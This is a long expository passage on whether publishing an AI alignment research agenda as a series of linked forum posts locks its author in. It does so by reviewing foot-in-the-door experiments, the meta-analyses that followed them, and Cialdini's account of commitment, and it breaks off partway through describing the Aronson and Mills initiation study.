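# Foot-in-the-Door Commitments and Serialized Argument in Alignment Research

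## The 1966 experiments and the question about serial posts

The foot-in-the-door effect is a finding in social psychology that people who first agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one than people who hear only the larger one. *Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reported the two field experiments that gave the effect its name, and psychologists have repeated and varied them since. The usual explanation is commitment, meaning an act or statement that ties a person to a later course of action or to a position. On this account, a person who agrees once takes on a little of a role, which makes it easier to agree again.

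Some AI alignment researchers publish a research agenda as a series of linked posts on a public forum, with later posts relying on earlier ones. This looks rather like agreeing to a long run of small requests. By the tenth post, an author may have put the same premises in writing, under her own name, nine times. Would that make her slower to drop the agenda than a colleague who knew the same facts but had published nothing?

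### Agendas and sequences

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. In *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers in the field, describes the larger aim of getting very powerful AI systems to share human values. It also acknowledges that researchers disagree about how hard the problem is. In such a field, an agenda can go years without a test that would settle whether it works, so an author's attachment to it can do much more damage than in a field where experiments eliminate bad ideas within months.

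In this report, a research agenda is a connected set of claims and planned work that a researcher pursues over years. The Alignment Forum's editors use the term more loosely. Their *Research Agendas* heading covers any post that lays out what a person or group is working on, or what they think others should work on, and its 107 posts include surveys and criticisms of other people's plans. *my research agenda and work* is typical of the narrower kind. Its author, a researcher with a background in computational neuroscience, wants to predict what the first transformative AI will look like in enough detail to foresee how its alignment might fail. The post combines finished work, planned work, and the beliefs about AI progress that make the plan seem worthwhile. Without any one of those beliefs, part of the plan would lose its justification. Agendas can also last a long time. Vanessa Kosoy's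 learning-theoretic agenda appears in the Forum's list both in its original form and as a status report for 2023.

The serial form comes from LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. He had been posting almost daily since 2006 on an earlier group blog, and readers came to call those posts the Sequences. Any LessWrong member can now create a sequence, an ordered set of posts, and add or remove posts later. LessWrong's staff recommend the format because it lets an author build towards a larger point than even a long post can make.

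Not every sequence is a chain of dependent steps, though. On the Alignment Forum, a sequence need only be several posts on one topic that together explore a thesis. On the EA Forum, its sister site for effective altruism, a sequence may be a set of posts on a common theme "or that build on each other", and an author can include other people's posts. *PSA*, a short post for newcomers daunted by the length of Yudkowsky's Sequences, reports a poll of eight people who had read them, including the writer, and seven thought they worked out of order. The question here is more interesting for a stricter kind of sequence, a series of linked posts by one author or team, published in order, in which later posts rely on earlier ones. "Serialized argument" here means the argument in such a series.

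The clearest examples date from the autumn of 2018, when the LessWrong team opened the Alignment Forum to the public with new sequences meant to introduce core ideas in the field. The launch notice promised about one post a day over the following weeks. One sequence was *Embedded Agency*, on agents that are part of the world they reason about, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that does mathematical work on alignment. Another was *Value Learning*, which Rohin Shah of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley partly wrote and partly compiled. MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced *Embedded Agency* as "introducing our research", so the sequence put the institute's programme on record as well as the two men's opinions.

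The other was Paul Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* (2018), about a proposal to train an AI system under the supervision of people assisted by earlier versions of it. The posts are ordered as an argument, with the problem first, then the intuitions behind the approach, then the scheme itself. Before they appeared, Christiano had advertised them as an "upcoming sequence", with a new one every two or three days. He also told readers that the intuitions might matter more than the scheme, which leaves an author some room to drop the scheme later without retracting much.

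Publicity and timing make it tempting to compare serial posts on the Forum with commitment research. The Forum's software copies each post to LessWrong, where any member can comment and vote on it, and the author's name and reputation score appear beside it. The Forum's founders chose a website over a journal because it allowed immediate publication and faster review by peers, so readers can start arguing with the first instalment before the last is written. The author of a journal article receives objections before publication and presents the finished argument whole, whereas a serial author may have to answer objections to step one in public before going on to step two.

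### What would count as lock-in

Stepwise lock-in is growing attachment to an agenda that results from having published its earlier steps and that exceeds what the evidence warrants. An author is not locked in if she grows more confident over a dozen posts because able critics attacked every one and found no flaw. Publishing caused her confidence, but the confidence is warranted. She is also not locked in if she continues because her grant has two years to run and she has no training in anything else. She may well be working on the agenda for longer than its merits justify, but the posts are not the reason. Lock-in requires that, with the same evidence, she would have given up the agenda sooner if she had not published the posts. Nobody can observe directly what she would have done, but experimenters can give one group a first step, withhold it from another, and compare the two, which is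 why the psychology matters.

The 1966 experiments measure only compliance, which is narrower than attachment. Compliance is agreeing to a request or carrying it out, and a person can comply without changing any belief. Someone who announces eight posts and delivers eight has complied with her own announcement, even if she stopped believing the thesis at post five. What a researcher chooses to work on is also separate from what she believes. She may continue with an agenda she no longer believes in because her collaborators depend on her, or leave one she still believes in for a job elsewhere. Evidence about compliance, belief or choice of work is therefore at best a hint about the other two.

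### The household survey

Freedman and Fraser wanted to know how to get people to do something they would rather not do without pressuring them. The idea that a small concession makes a larger one more likely was already familiar, and they cited its use on prisoners of war. But nobody had tested it in a controlled experiment like theirs, in which some people received a small request and later a large one (the target request), while a control group received only the target request.

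For the first experiment a man telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, whose numbers the researchers had picked at random from the directory. He gave his name and said he was from the California Consumers' Group. What happened next depended on the group:

- In the performance group he asked whether the woman would answer some questions about household products for a public-service publication, and if she agreed he put eight harmless questions to her about the soaps she used.
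- In the agree-only group he made the same request, but when a woman said yes he told her that he was just lining up respondents and would be in touch if he needed her.
- In the familiarization group he described the organisation and its survey and asked for nothing.

Three days later the caller rang all of these women again, and rang the control group for the first time. The target request was to let five or six men come into her home one morning for about two hours, with full freedom to go through the cupboards and storage places, to list and classify every household product she had. The caller noted each answer and said he was only collecting names. No visits took place, so the results count verbal consent.

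Each group had 36 women. In the performance group, 19 agreed (52.8%), compared with 12 (33.3%) in the agree-only group, 10 (27.8%) in the familiarization group, and 8 (22.2%) in the control group. The difference between the performance and control groups is the foot-in-the-door effect. A gap that wide would occur by chance fewer than two times in a hundred.

The two middle groups tested which part of the first call made women more likely to agree to the second request. Hearing the man's voice once before and learning that he was harmless seems to have made little difference, since 10 of 36 women agreed, compared with 8 in the group that got no first call. The agree-only result is more relevant to announced sequences. Of the women who had only promised to answer questions, 12 agreed to the second request, compared with 19 of those who had answered them, but with groups of this size the difference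 is not statistically significant. If the difference is real, announcing a series should bind its author less than writing it.

About a third of the women who got the small request refused it, and none of them later agreed to the large one. Freedman and Fraser still counted them in their groups. A blogger for psychology teachers noted in Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* that the published percentages therefore understate how often women who agreed to the first request went on to agree to the second. In a group of 36, about 24 women agreed to the small request, and 19 of those, or 79%, agreed to the large one. That 79% can't be fairly compared with the control group's 22%, because the women who agreed to the first request were more obliging to begin with, and there is no way to identify equally obliging women in the control group. Counting everyone keeps the groups comparable,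 so the 30-point gap between 52.8% and 22.2% is the fair measure.

A worse problem is that one man made all the calls, and he knew which women he had spoken to before and what he had asked them. If he expected the performance group to say yes, he may have sounded friendlier or more confident with them without meaning to. Freedman and Fraser also added the familiarization group after they had finished calling the other three, so women were not randomly assigned to it.

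### The lawn sign

The second and more famous experiment dealt with the first of these faults. This time the experimenters visited every third or fourth house on a block and made one of four small requests. They asked the resident either to display a three-inch-square sign in a window of the house or car, or to sign a petition to California's senators for legislation. The sign or petition promoted either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different experimenter, who did not know what had happened on the first visit, came on behalf of a different organisation. This experimenter showed the resident a photograph of a large, badly lettered sign reading "Drive Carefully" that hid much of the front of a house, and asked to put one like it on the lawn for a week or a little longer.

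The arrangement let Freedman and Fraser vary both whether the first request concerned the same issue as the lawn sign and whether it involved the same kind of task. The analysis covered 112 people, 105 of them women.

| First request | Issue | Task | Agreed to the lawn sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small safe-driving sign | same | same | 76.0% (19 of 25) |
| Safe-driving petition | same | different | 47.8% (11 of 23) |
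| Small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | different | same | 47.6% (10 of 21) |
| "Keep California beautiful" petition | different | different | 47.4% (9 of 19) |
| None (control group) | | | 16.7% (4 of 24) |

The surprising result is in the bottom two rows. People who had been asked to sign a petition about scenery, whether or not they signed it, were nearly three times as likely as the control group to accept an ugly traffic sign on their lawn, even though a different visitor made the second request. Neither a sense of obligation to the first visitor nor a growing interest in road safety can explain this.

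For the question about serial posts, the top row matters more, because lock-in requires the earlier steps to bind a researcher to this agenda, not just make her more willing to do what strangers ask. The closest parallel in the experiment is the increase from 47% to 76% when the small and large signs shared both issue and task. That increase is the least reliable result in the study. The 76% group does not differ significantly from any one of the other three treated groups, and with around twenty people per group, two people answering differently would shift the percentage by about ten points.

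The use of street blocks makes the comparison between first requests less reliable. To stop neighbours from comparing notes, Freedman and Fraser gave every treated household on a block the same first request. If one block had unusually many public-spirited people, its request would look more effective than it was. Freedman and Fraser tried to choose similar neighbourhoods. They do not report assigning the blocks at random, although Macmillan Learning's blogger describes the procedure that way. The same blocks also contained control households, about one for every four treated ones, so this problem affects comparisons with the control group less.

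The second experiment establishes the effect of being asked a small request, though popular accounts usually describe it as showing what happens after people agree to one. Its percentages again include everyone the first visitor approached. Freedman and Fraser wrote that the four groups did not differ much in how many people agreed the first time, but never gave the figure. Some later writers report that nearly everyone agreed, but the blogger found no source for this in the paper. It is reasonable to infer that agreeing produces the effect, and the household survey supports this, because everyone there who refused the small request also refused the large one.

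### The guess about self-image

Freedman and Fraser tentatively suggested why signing a petition about scenery could make someone more willing to put a traffic sign on the lawn. A person who has agreed to a request may come to see herself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing", someone who cooperates with good causes and acts on what she believes. She may feel differently about getting involved at all, even if her views of road safety, signs and the visitor stay the same. That would explain why the first request could work even when it differed from the second in every respect.

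Psychologists usually state this idea in terms of self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem set out in the same decade. The theory holds that people infer their own attitudes from their past behaviour, much as they would infer a stranger's. Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter, applies it to the foot-in-the-door effect. A person does a small favour without being paid or pressured. With no outside reason for having done it, she concludes that she must be a helpful person or must care about the cause, and she answers the larger request as such a person would. If the first visitor had offered her ten dollars, the money would explain the favour and she would learn nothing about herself. The chapter also states that the technique often doubles or triples the rate of agreement, which fits the 1966 results but overstates the average effect in later studies.

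Neither experiment tests the idea that people infer what kind of person they are from what they have agreed to do. Nobody asked the housewives or the homeowners how they saw themselves, before or after. The idea would easily extend to an author who writes three unpaid posts defending an approach and concludes from them that she believes in it, but it is untested even for the original participants. The lawn-sign study also cannot exclude at least one more mundane explanation. It had no group that received a friendly visit without a request, so some of the people who agreed may simply have become less wary of strangers on the doorstep. The familiarization calls in the household survey suggest that mere contact does little, but a visit may have a different effect from a telephone call.

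Freedman and Fraser used causes that hardly anybody opposes, and they warned that it had yet to be shown whether the technique would work for a product, a candidate or a dogma. A homeowner who accepts the lawn sign is not changing her mind, since she already favoured safe driving. An alignment agenda is a contested claim about what will and will not make powerful AI safe, and its author can expect informed opponents in the comments under the first Forum post. In that respect, arguing for an agenda is much closer to promoting a dogma than to asking someone to display a sign.

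## What the meta-analyses of foot-in-the-door found

The 1966 experiments had about 250 participants in total, all Californians. Psychologists later repeated the procedure with other requests, causes and people. By the early 1980s they had enough results for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies of the same question. Beaman, Cole and colleagues (1983) collected 120 experimental groups. In nearly half of them, the small request either made no difference or left people less willing to agree to the large one. This is a weaker record than Macmillan's textbook chapter suggests when it credits the technique with often doubling or tripling agreement.

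Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) found in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* that the effect size r was only .17 even under the best conditions. This r is a correlation that is 0 when the small request makes no difference and 1 when it completely decides the outcome. If about half of all participants agree to the target request, an r of .17 means that the treated group agrees about 17 percentage points more often than the control group. The same r means a smaller gap when agreement is rarer. For comparison, the r for the 1966 household survey works out to about .32.

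They also found that the technique works only with prosocial topics. Freedman and Fraser had left open whether it would work for a product, a candidate or a dogma, and this result suggests it would not. An alignment researcher no doubt thinks of her agenda as a good cause, but the typical causes in these experiments are ones that hardly anybody disputes. Participants usually gave time or money, and did not have to defend a claim against people who thought it false.

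The effect was weaker when the first request came with an incentive. Self-perception theory predicts this, because people can attribute the favour to the incentive. But the theory also predicts that people should learn more about themselves from a more demanding favour, and Dillard and colleagues found no sign that more effort in the first request led to more agreement to the second. They concluded that the theory was seriously flawed. The delay between the two requests made no difference either, so the effect could carry over between serial posts that appear days or weeks apart.

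### Small experiments and a modest effect

Suppose that 41.5% of people agree without the small request and 58.5% agree after it, which is an effect of this strength. With 37 people in each group, about typical for this research, the treated group would do no better than the control group in roughly nine experiments out of a hundred by chance alone. In about seven out of ten, the difference would be too small to reach statistical significance. If Beaman and colleagues counted every non-significant result as "no effect", a modest real effect could therefore explain a failure rate of nearly half. If they counted only experiments with no difference or a reversal, chance can't account for so many failures at this strength. Either the effect is usually weaker, or the small request backfires in some situations. Later experiments give good evidence that it sometimes does backfire.

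The same arithmetic may explain why the early results were so large. With groups of that size, a gap has to reach about 23 points to be significant. If the true gap is 17, every experiment that reaches significance will exaggerate it, and the household survey's 30 points may well be an example. Freedman and Fraser did nothing wrong. A small experiment on a modest effect can reach significance only by luck, and people remember the significant results.

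### The experiments that may be missing

Meta-analyses have the same problem if psychologists leave their failed studies unpublished. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough check so far. It examined the broader question of how doing one good or bad deed changes what people do at the next opportunity, and gathered 217 comparisons, with 31,242 participants, in which the first deed was good. Of these, 37 came from foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, dating from 1972 to 2018.

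They measured the effect with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in units of the spread within them. For the foot-in-the-door studies g was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.59. (In the paper the figure carries a minus sign, because the coding treats consistent behaviour as negative.) Standard formulas put the other results on roughly the same scale:

| Source | What the figure covers | Result as counted or published | On the scale of g |
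|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and Fraser | Household survey, performance group | 22.2% to 52.8% | 0.75 |
| Dillard and colleagues | Best conditions | r = .17 | 0.35 |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Prosocial requests, one session | g = 0.44 | 0.44 |

The 1984 and 2024 averages are fairly close, and both are roughly half the size of the effect in the first experiment. The 2024 average is higher, but its confidence interval includes the 1984 average. An effect of 0.44 is ordinary for social psychology, slightly above the middle of the range usually reported in the field. Ferguson and colleagues found no relation between the year of a foot-in-the-door study and the size of its effect.

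Fern, Monroe and Avila (1986) and Pascual and Guéguen (2005) also carried out meta-analyses, and Burger's *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (1999) reviewed the experiments and several meta-analyses. Ferguson and colleagues list all three among the works that reliably found the effect. Their own figure covers only requests for help, the kind for which Dillard and colleagues found that the technique works.

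It also covers only experiments in which both requests came in the same session. Ferguson and colleagues excluded longer gaps because participants might do other good or bad deeds in the meantime. The rule is sensible for their purpose, but it excludes designs like Freedman and Fraser's, with gaps of three days and two weeks, and it would exclude anything resembling a series of posts. The 1984 finding about delay is still the better evidence on lasting effects, even though it is forty years older.

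Ferguson and colleagues used two statistical tests to examine how much unpublished failures inflate the 0.44. The first checks whether smaller studies report larger effects, as they would if small studies were published only when their results were striking. They found no such pattern. The second estimates how much more likely significant results are to be available than non-significant ones, then recalculates the average. This test detected bias, but the corrected average was 0.47, slightly higher than the original. The team did not treat 0.47 as a better estimate and concluded that they could not rule out that 0.44 is too high.

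That caution seems right, because tests of this kind are weak with only 37 comparisons, none with more than 229 people. The lack of unpublished foot-in-the-door data is more worrying. The team asked other researchers for unpublished results and obtained 58 comparisons, about a quarter of the total, but none came from the foot-in-the-door literature. Perhaps everyone who ran a foot-in-the-door experiment published it, but it is far more likely that the failed experiments of the 1970s can no longer be recovered. Labeling adds to the problem, because Ferguson and colleagues classed a study as foot-in-the-door if the original researchers had called it that. From 2001 onwards, a psychologist who found that one good deed made people less helpful could publish the result as moral licensing instead, which means treating a past good deed as permission for a bad one.

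A large preregistered replication would settle more than any of these corrections. Moral licensing has had one, in which many laboratories repeated the best-known licensing experiment with more than 3,000 people and found an effect of 0.15, where the original had reported 0.87. Door-in-the-face, a technique closely related to foot-in-the-door, replicated better. The requester first asks for something so large that almost everyone refuses, then asks for what he really wanted. Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the classic experiment that Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975) reported in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, and got similarly high rates of agreement 45 years later. So compliance techniques from that period can hold up, but this result doesn't show that foot-in-the-door does.

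In studies not labelled foot-in-the-door, Ferguson and colleagues found that a first good deed had practically no average effect on later good deeds (g = 0.03, from 109 comparisons). They ran a second meta-analysis of 132 comparisons in which people began by doing something bad, or by recalling or imagining it. These people showed no reliable tendency to carry on behaving badly, and when given a chance to do good, they took it more often than the control group did. A strong general drive to repeat past behavior should have shown up in at least some of these studies, but the effect appeared reliably only where someone asked for a bit of help and then for more.

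This weakens a simple argument from foot-in-the-door to lock-in, which assumes that people tend to stay consistent with whatever they have done before. The broad evidence doesn't show such a tendency. Ferguson and colleagues could not say exactly what makes the foot-in-the-door studies different, but they point out that both acts in these studies are a kind of helping and that the second is always bigger. Similarly, later posts in a sequence tend to claim more than earlier ones, but agreeing with one's own earlier posts isn't a kind of helping.

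### When the first step backfires

The average effect is 0.44, but Ferguson and colleagues estimated that the true effect varies between foot-in-the-door studies with a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the small request has no effect or reduces compliance in about one experimental set-up in ten. Repeating the study with more people in those set-ups would only confirm this.

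Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, found one such set-up. After people had agreed to a small request, either the same person or someone new made a larger one, either immediately or two days later. Three of the four combinations raised agreement above the control group's. But when the same person asked again immediately, people were less likely to agree than the control group, who had heard only the large request.

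Guéguen and Jacob (2001), in *Fund-Raising on the Web*, emailed 1,008 people chosen at random from mailing lists and invited them to visit a humanitarian organisation's website. Some visitors saw a petition and then a request for a donation, while others saw only the request. The petition increased donations even though the request came on the next page and from the same organisation, which is close to the combination that backfired for Chartrand and colleagues. People may find it easier to refuse a web page than a person, so visitors may have felt less pressure to resist. The experiment shows that the effect does not depend on a voice or a face, which makes it slightly more plausible among people who deal with each other through a forum.

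Some people seem to react the other way whatever the timing. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) asked students to sign a letter to the president urging aid for the homeless, and a few days later a caller asked them to take part in a food drive. Students with a clear and settled idea of who they were agreed more often if they had signed the letter, which is the usual effect, while those with a vague idea agreed less often. A second study with different requests and another charity found the same pattern. Researchers with strong views about alignment presumably have a fairly clear idea of themselves as researchers, so if the finding carries over at all, they are among the more susceptible.

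The size of the first request may also matter. Ferguson and colleagues cite Burger's review, which found that larger first requests lead to consistent behaviour more often than smaller ones. Dillard and colleagues, however, found that effort made no difference. Ferguson and colleagues also tested for an effect of effort by comparing first deeds that people performed with ones they only imagined. At first the real deeds seemed to produce more consistency. But foot-in-the-door studies always use real deeds, and the advantage was no longer significant once the team controlled for which literature a study came from.

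None of the three tests is very good. Whether people performed a deed or only imagined it is a crude measure of effort, as the 2024 team acknowledge, since wearing a badge and giving up an afternoon both count as performing. Comparing larger with smaller first requests across many experiments is unreliable because the experiments may also differ in the cause or in the size of the second request. The result matters a good deal for serial posts, since a careful technical post can take weeks to write and involves its author far more than answering eight questions about soap. If involvement drives the effect, the experiments understate what writing might do to an author, but if it doesn't, the extra effort gives no reason to expect a larger effect.

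The evidence comparing carrying out a request with only agreeing to it is weaker. The household survey had too few women in each group to settle the question. Ferguson and colleagues grouped promises to do something later with answers to hypothetical choices, as imagined deeds, so their figures can't show the effect of a promise alone.

People who refuse the first request are harder to study. In the household survey none of them agreed to the large request, but they may have been the least obliging women in the sample. Self-perception theory predicts that refusing will itself reduce later agreement, because a person who turns down a good cause learns that she isn't the helpful type. Door-in-the-face experiments seem to contradict this, because refusing the first request makes people more likely to agree to the next one. Dillard and colleagues found that this technique works about as well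 as foot-in-the-door (r = .15), but only if the second request follows quickly. A defender of the theory could reply that people learn nothing about their character by refusing an outrageous request, since anybody would refuse it. That seems fair, but it means that the theory makes a clear prediction only for refusals of small, reasonable requests, and the people who refuse those may already be less obliging.

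A forum post looks binding largely because other people see it, but the effect of an audience is also unclear. Ferguson and colleagues describe one experiment, by Kristofferson and colleagues (2014), in which a public show of support followed by a public request made people less helpful, while private support made them more helpful. In Ferguson and colleagues' own data, it made no significant difference whether the same audience or two separate audiences appeared to observe the two acts, though only 28 of the comparisons had separate audiences.

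### Six explanations at once

Burger explains the uneven results by arguing that a small request can set off several psychological processes together, and that some of these work against the others. He identifies six:

- Self-perception leads a person to conclude from her first yes that she is someone who helps.
- Consistency is the wish to have one's actions match one another.
- Commitment ties her to a cause or task that she has already taken up.
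- Attribution is the search for a cause of somebody's behaviour, and it can lead her to a reason, such as a payment, that has nothing to do with her own character.
- Conformity makes her look to what other people do, so hearing that most people refuse makes it easier to refuse.
- Reactance is resistance to feeling pushed, and a second request that follows too quickly can provoke it.

He concludes from individual experiments and several meta-analyses that each of the six processes can influence whether people agree. On this view, the immediate second request backfires because reactance outweighs the other processes, and an incentive weakens the effect because people think they agreed to the first request for the incentive.

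This is a sensible way to read a messy literature, but Burger uses the combined processes to explain the experiments that worked, the ones that did nothing and the ones that lowered agreement. An explanation that fits every outcome can't be proved wrong unless someone says in advance which process will dominate in a given case. For a new case, such as an author deciding whether to write the sixth post of a series, the list includes reasons to expect stickiness and reasons to expect none, but not how much weight to give each.

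Some researchers have tested the processes separately, for example by measuring how much each participant cares about being consistent. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) summarises earlier work in which a strong preference for consistency increased the foot-in-the-door effect. This is evidence that the desire to be consistent contributes to the effect. The average effect may therefore be a poor guide to how any individual author would respond. Someone who prides herself on never contradicting herself in print could be much more susceptible than the pooled rates suggest, while a colleague who enjoys changing her mind in public could be hardly susceptible at all.

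The best evidence for self-perception comes from Burger and Guadagno's third study. Participants rated themselves after a foot-in-the-door procedure, and the changes in their self-ratings followed the pattern of agreement in the first two studies. The 1966 experiments had not measured such changes. Dillard and colleagues doubted the theory, and Ferguson and colleagues found no support for two of its predictions, that the effect should be stronger for real deeds and for acts in the same domain. But both groups were comparing studies that differed in many ways besides effort and domain. Burger and Guadagno measured the supposed cause directly within one experiment, which is usually more informative about mechanism. Self-perception probably explains some of the effect, but their result doesn't show that it explains most of it.

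Which process is at work matters for lock-in. Self-perception could affect an author who has no readers, because she would learn what she believes from her own drafts. Consistency might bind her only while she or others remember what she wrote. Reactance requires pressure from someone else, and in most weeks nobody else is asking a researcher to write the next post.

### Helping a cause and arguing for it

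The 0.44 in the 2024 meta-analysis is based on whether people agreed to requests for help, not on whether their opinions changed. A student who joins a food drive after signing a letter may hold the same views as before about why people are homeless. The averages are evidence about compliance, so they can't show on their own that authors come to believe their own agendas.

Ferguson and colleagues also describe some experiments in which the first step was closer to stating a view than to doing a favour. In the licensing experiment that the many laboratories later repeated, Monin and Miller (2001) gave people a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. When they then judged an imaginary hiring decision, they were more likely than the comparison groups to express discriminatory attitudes. Stating an opinion had, if anything, made it easier to act against it, though the effect was much weaker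 when the experiment was repeated.

Experiments in which people wrote about themselves were no more conclusive. Aquino and colleagues (2009) asked participants to write about having moral traits, and they then behaved more helpfully than participants who had written about neutral traits. Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) used the same task and found that people gave less to charity afterwards. Blanken and colleagues (2014) repeated the task and found no effect.

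None of these people was defending a contested claim, so the results are weak evidence about a researcher with an agenda. But they make it unsafe to assume that putting something in writing commits a person more strongly than doing a favour. Arguing for a position might plausibly commit her less, because writing out her reasons may show her how weak they are, while someone who only signs a petition can assume afterwards that she had good reasons.

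## Cialdini's account of which commitments bind

Robert Cialdini, the social psychologist behind the door-in-the-face experiment, makes a more definite claim than Burger about which first steps bind people. He wrote *Influence*, a popular book about how people get others to say yes, after training undercover with salespeople, fund-raisers and recruiters for nearly three years alongside his laboratory work. In it, he argues that a commitment does most to change a person's self-image and later behaviour when it is active, public and effortful, and when the person feels they chose it freely. He thinks free choice matters more than the other three conditions combined.

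A signed post that took a month to write, and that nobody asked for, seems to meet all four conditions. If Cialdini is right, serial authors are close to an ideal case for stepwise lock-in. Whether they are depends on how good the evidence for each condition is, and on whether that evidence concerns what people do or what they believe.

### How a commitment outlasts its first reason

Cialdini notes that consistency is usually a virtue. People distrust someone who changes her mind every week, and a person who has settled a question can stop spending time on it. The trouble comes when people stay consistent in order to avoid thinking. He describes an introductory lecture on transcendental meditation at which his friend, a logician, demolished the lecturers' argument in less than two minutes. Members of the audience then crowded forward to pay their deposits. One of them, a student short of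 money, explained that he had meant to wait until the next meeting but decided to pay at once after hearing the objections, because otherwise he would go home, think about them and never sign up. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that when someone publishes under criticism, a good objection may hasten the commitment it ought to prevent.

By commitment Cialdini means taking a stand or going on record. Like Bem, he holds that people learn what they believe by looking at what they have done. A written statement is especially hard to explain away, because the writer can't forget it or deny it to herself. His main example is the political essays written by American prisoners of war. Other people add to the pressure by assuming that the writer meant what she wrote. When Jones and Harris showed people an essay in favour of Fidel Castro, readers guessed that the writer liked Castro even when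 they knew he had had no choice of side. A reputation can change behaviour too. Housewives in New Haven who heard that others considered them charitable gave much more to a multiple sclerosis collection.

The most important part of Cialdini's argument for research is his claim that once a person sees herself as committed, she starts to notice facts that favour her choice and finds the arguments for it more persuasive than before. He says such commitments "grow their own legs", because the new reasons can sustain them after the original reason is gone. This is how he explains low-balling, in which a car dealer offers a bargain price and withdraws it once the customer has decided to buy.

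If this happens to researchers, it locks in their beliefs as well as their behaviour, and a researcher could hardly detect it in herself because she would have plenty of sincere reasons to continue. But people also discover real reasons in favour of an approach by working on it for a year. Whether she is locked in depends on whether she looked as hard for reasons against it. Cialdini's showroom stories can't settle that, because he mostly infers the new reasons from the fact that customers still bought the car.

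### Saying yes by doing something

Cioffi and Garner (1996), in *On Doing the Decision*, come closer to observing those reasons. They asked undergraduates to volunteer for a university committee in one study and for a sex and AIDS education project in another. Some students indicated their choice by affirming it on two items of a form, and others by skipping two items that affirmed the opposite. Students who had chosen actively, by affirming, held their decision more strongly than those who had skipped items, and the difference lasted over six weeks. In the education project, choosing actively also affected what they did afterwards. Those who had actively agreed gave more kinds of reasons for agreeing, as Cialdini's account predicts. Those who had actively refused saw themselves as more resistant to social influence.

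So there is evidence here about both belief and behaviour, which is unusual in this literature. But Blissbook's *To Commit is Legit*, a company blog post and not a strong source, describes students darkening a "yes" box and then copying out a statement that affirmed their decision. If that is accurate, the active volunteers also did more work and wrote a small pledge, so the active form may have involved more than activity.

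The two sets of volunteers are also hard to compare, because a student who is tired or barely reads the form will skip the items. Skipping counts as volunteering on one form and refusing on the other. The active volunteers will therefore include fewer half-hearted people, even if ticking a box has no effect on anyone. The 1966 household survey avoided this problem by counting everybody the caller had approached.

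Field experiments on "active decisions", in which organisers ask people to say either yes or no, give the idea some support. *Active Decisions and Pro-Social Behavior* (Stutzer, Goette and Zehnder) reports a large experiment on blood donation in which the method substantially increased donations among people who had not fully formed their preferences beforehand. In *Think about it, and decide*, Buffat, Goette and Grassi (2015) tried to separate two possible effects of such a request, making people reflect and stopping them from putting the decision off. In their experiments on organ donation, reflection had a significant negative effect. This makes it harder to extend the result from box-ticking to essays, since writing an argument involves a good deal of reflection.

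### Going on record

For public commitments, Cialdini relies on Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), in which 101 New York University students matched a line with one of three others after seeing answers that supposedly came from three fellow students. On 24 of the 36 trials, these answers were unanimous and plainly wrong. Students who sat in separate booths and wrote nothing down first went along with the wrong answers 5.92 times on average. The average was 3.90 for those who first wrote their own answer on a Magic Pad, a toy slate that wipes clean, and 1.38 for those who wrote it on a sheet that they signed and handed in. Cialdini describes these three groups and concludes that public commitment made people the most stubborn, but he leaves out a group who wrote their answers on an unsigned sheet and threw it away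 afterwards. They went along 1.37 times, so handing in a signed sheet added nothing. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with an unsigned sheet felt as though others could see it. It is equally possible that a lasting written record binds people whether or not anyone reads it, in which case an author's private notes would bind her about as much as her posts.

The students' first estimates were nearly always right, although Cialdini describes the other students' answers as new evidence that those estimates were wrong. Commitment made the students more accurate by helping them trust their own eyes against a unanimous group. Deutsch and Gerard themselves wrote that social pressure can support a person's independence as well as undermine it. The experiment therefore can't show that people who go on record resist good evidence, which is what lock-in requires. An author who holds her ground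 against a hostile comment thread may be right. The students' answers are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since some who went along with the group may have known which line matched.

Cialdini also cites a study of experimental juries of six or twelve people deciding a close case. The juries deadlocked significantly more often when jurors voted by show of hands than by secret ballot. This is closer to a research dispute, because reasonable people could disagree about the answer. The outcome was again a vote, so jurors may have privately changed their minds and been embarrassed to show it.

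Much of his other evidence consists of stories from people who have something to sell or a success to report. Operators of weight-loss clinics told him that clients did better if they showed their written goals to friends, and one woman said she quit smoking by giving signed promises to everyone whose respect she wanted. People whose promises failed are presumably less likely to write to an author about them. In their review of the field, *Commitment and Consistency* (2022), Isenberg and Brauer agree that public commitments produce more compliance than private ones, but they cite a handbook chapter that Cialdini co-wrote, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In the experiment by Kristofferson and colleagues, by contrast, people who had shown their support publicly became less helpful.

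### Paying to get in

Effort is the condition that sounds most like research. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills tested whether suffering for something makes people value it more. To rule out the alternative explanation that only the keenest people put up with a hard initiation, they randomly assigned 63 college women to three ways of joining a discussion group on the psychology of sex.

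Women in the severe group had to pass an "embarrassment test" by reading 12 obscene words and two explicit passages from novels aloud to a male experimenter. Those in the mild group read five tamer words, such as "virgin", and the control group read nothing. Each woman then listened through headphones to a discussion she believed was live. It was a recording of three students talking haltingly about the sexual behaviour of animals, which Aronson and Mills had made as boring as they could. Afterwards she rated the discussion and its members on 17 scales from 0 to 15.

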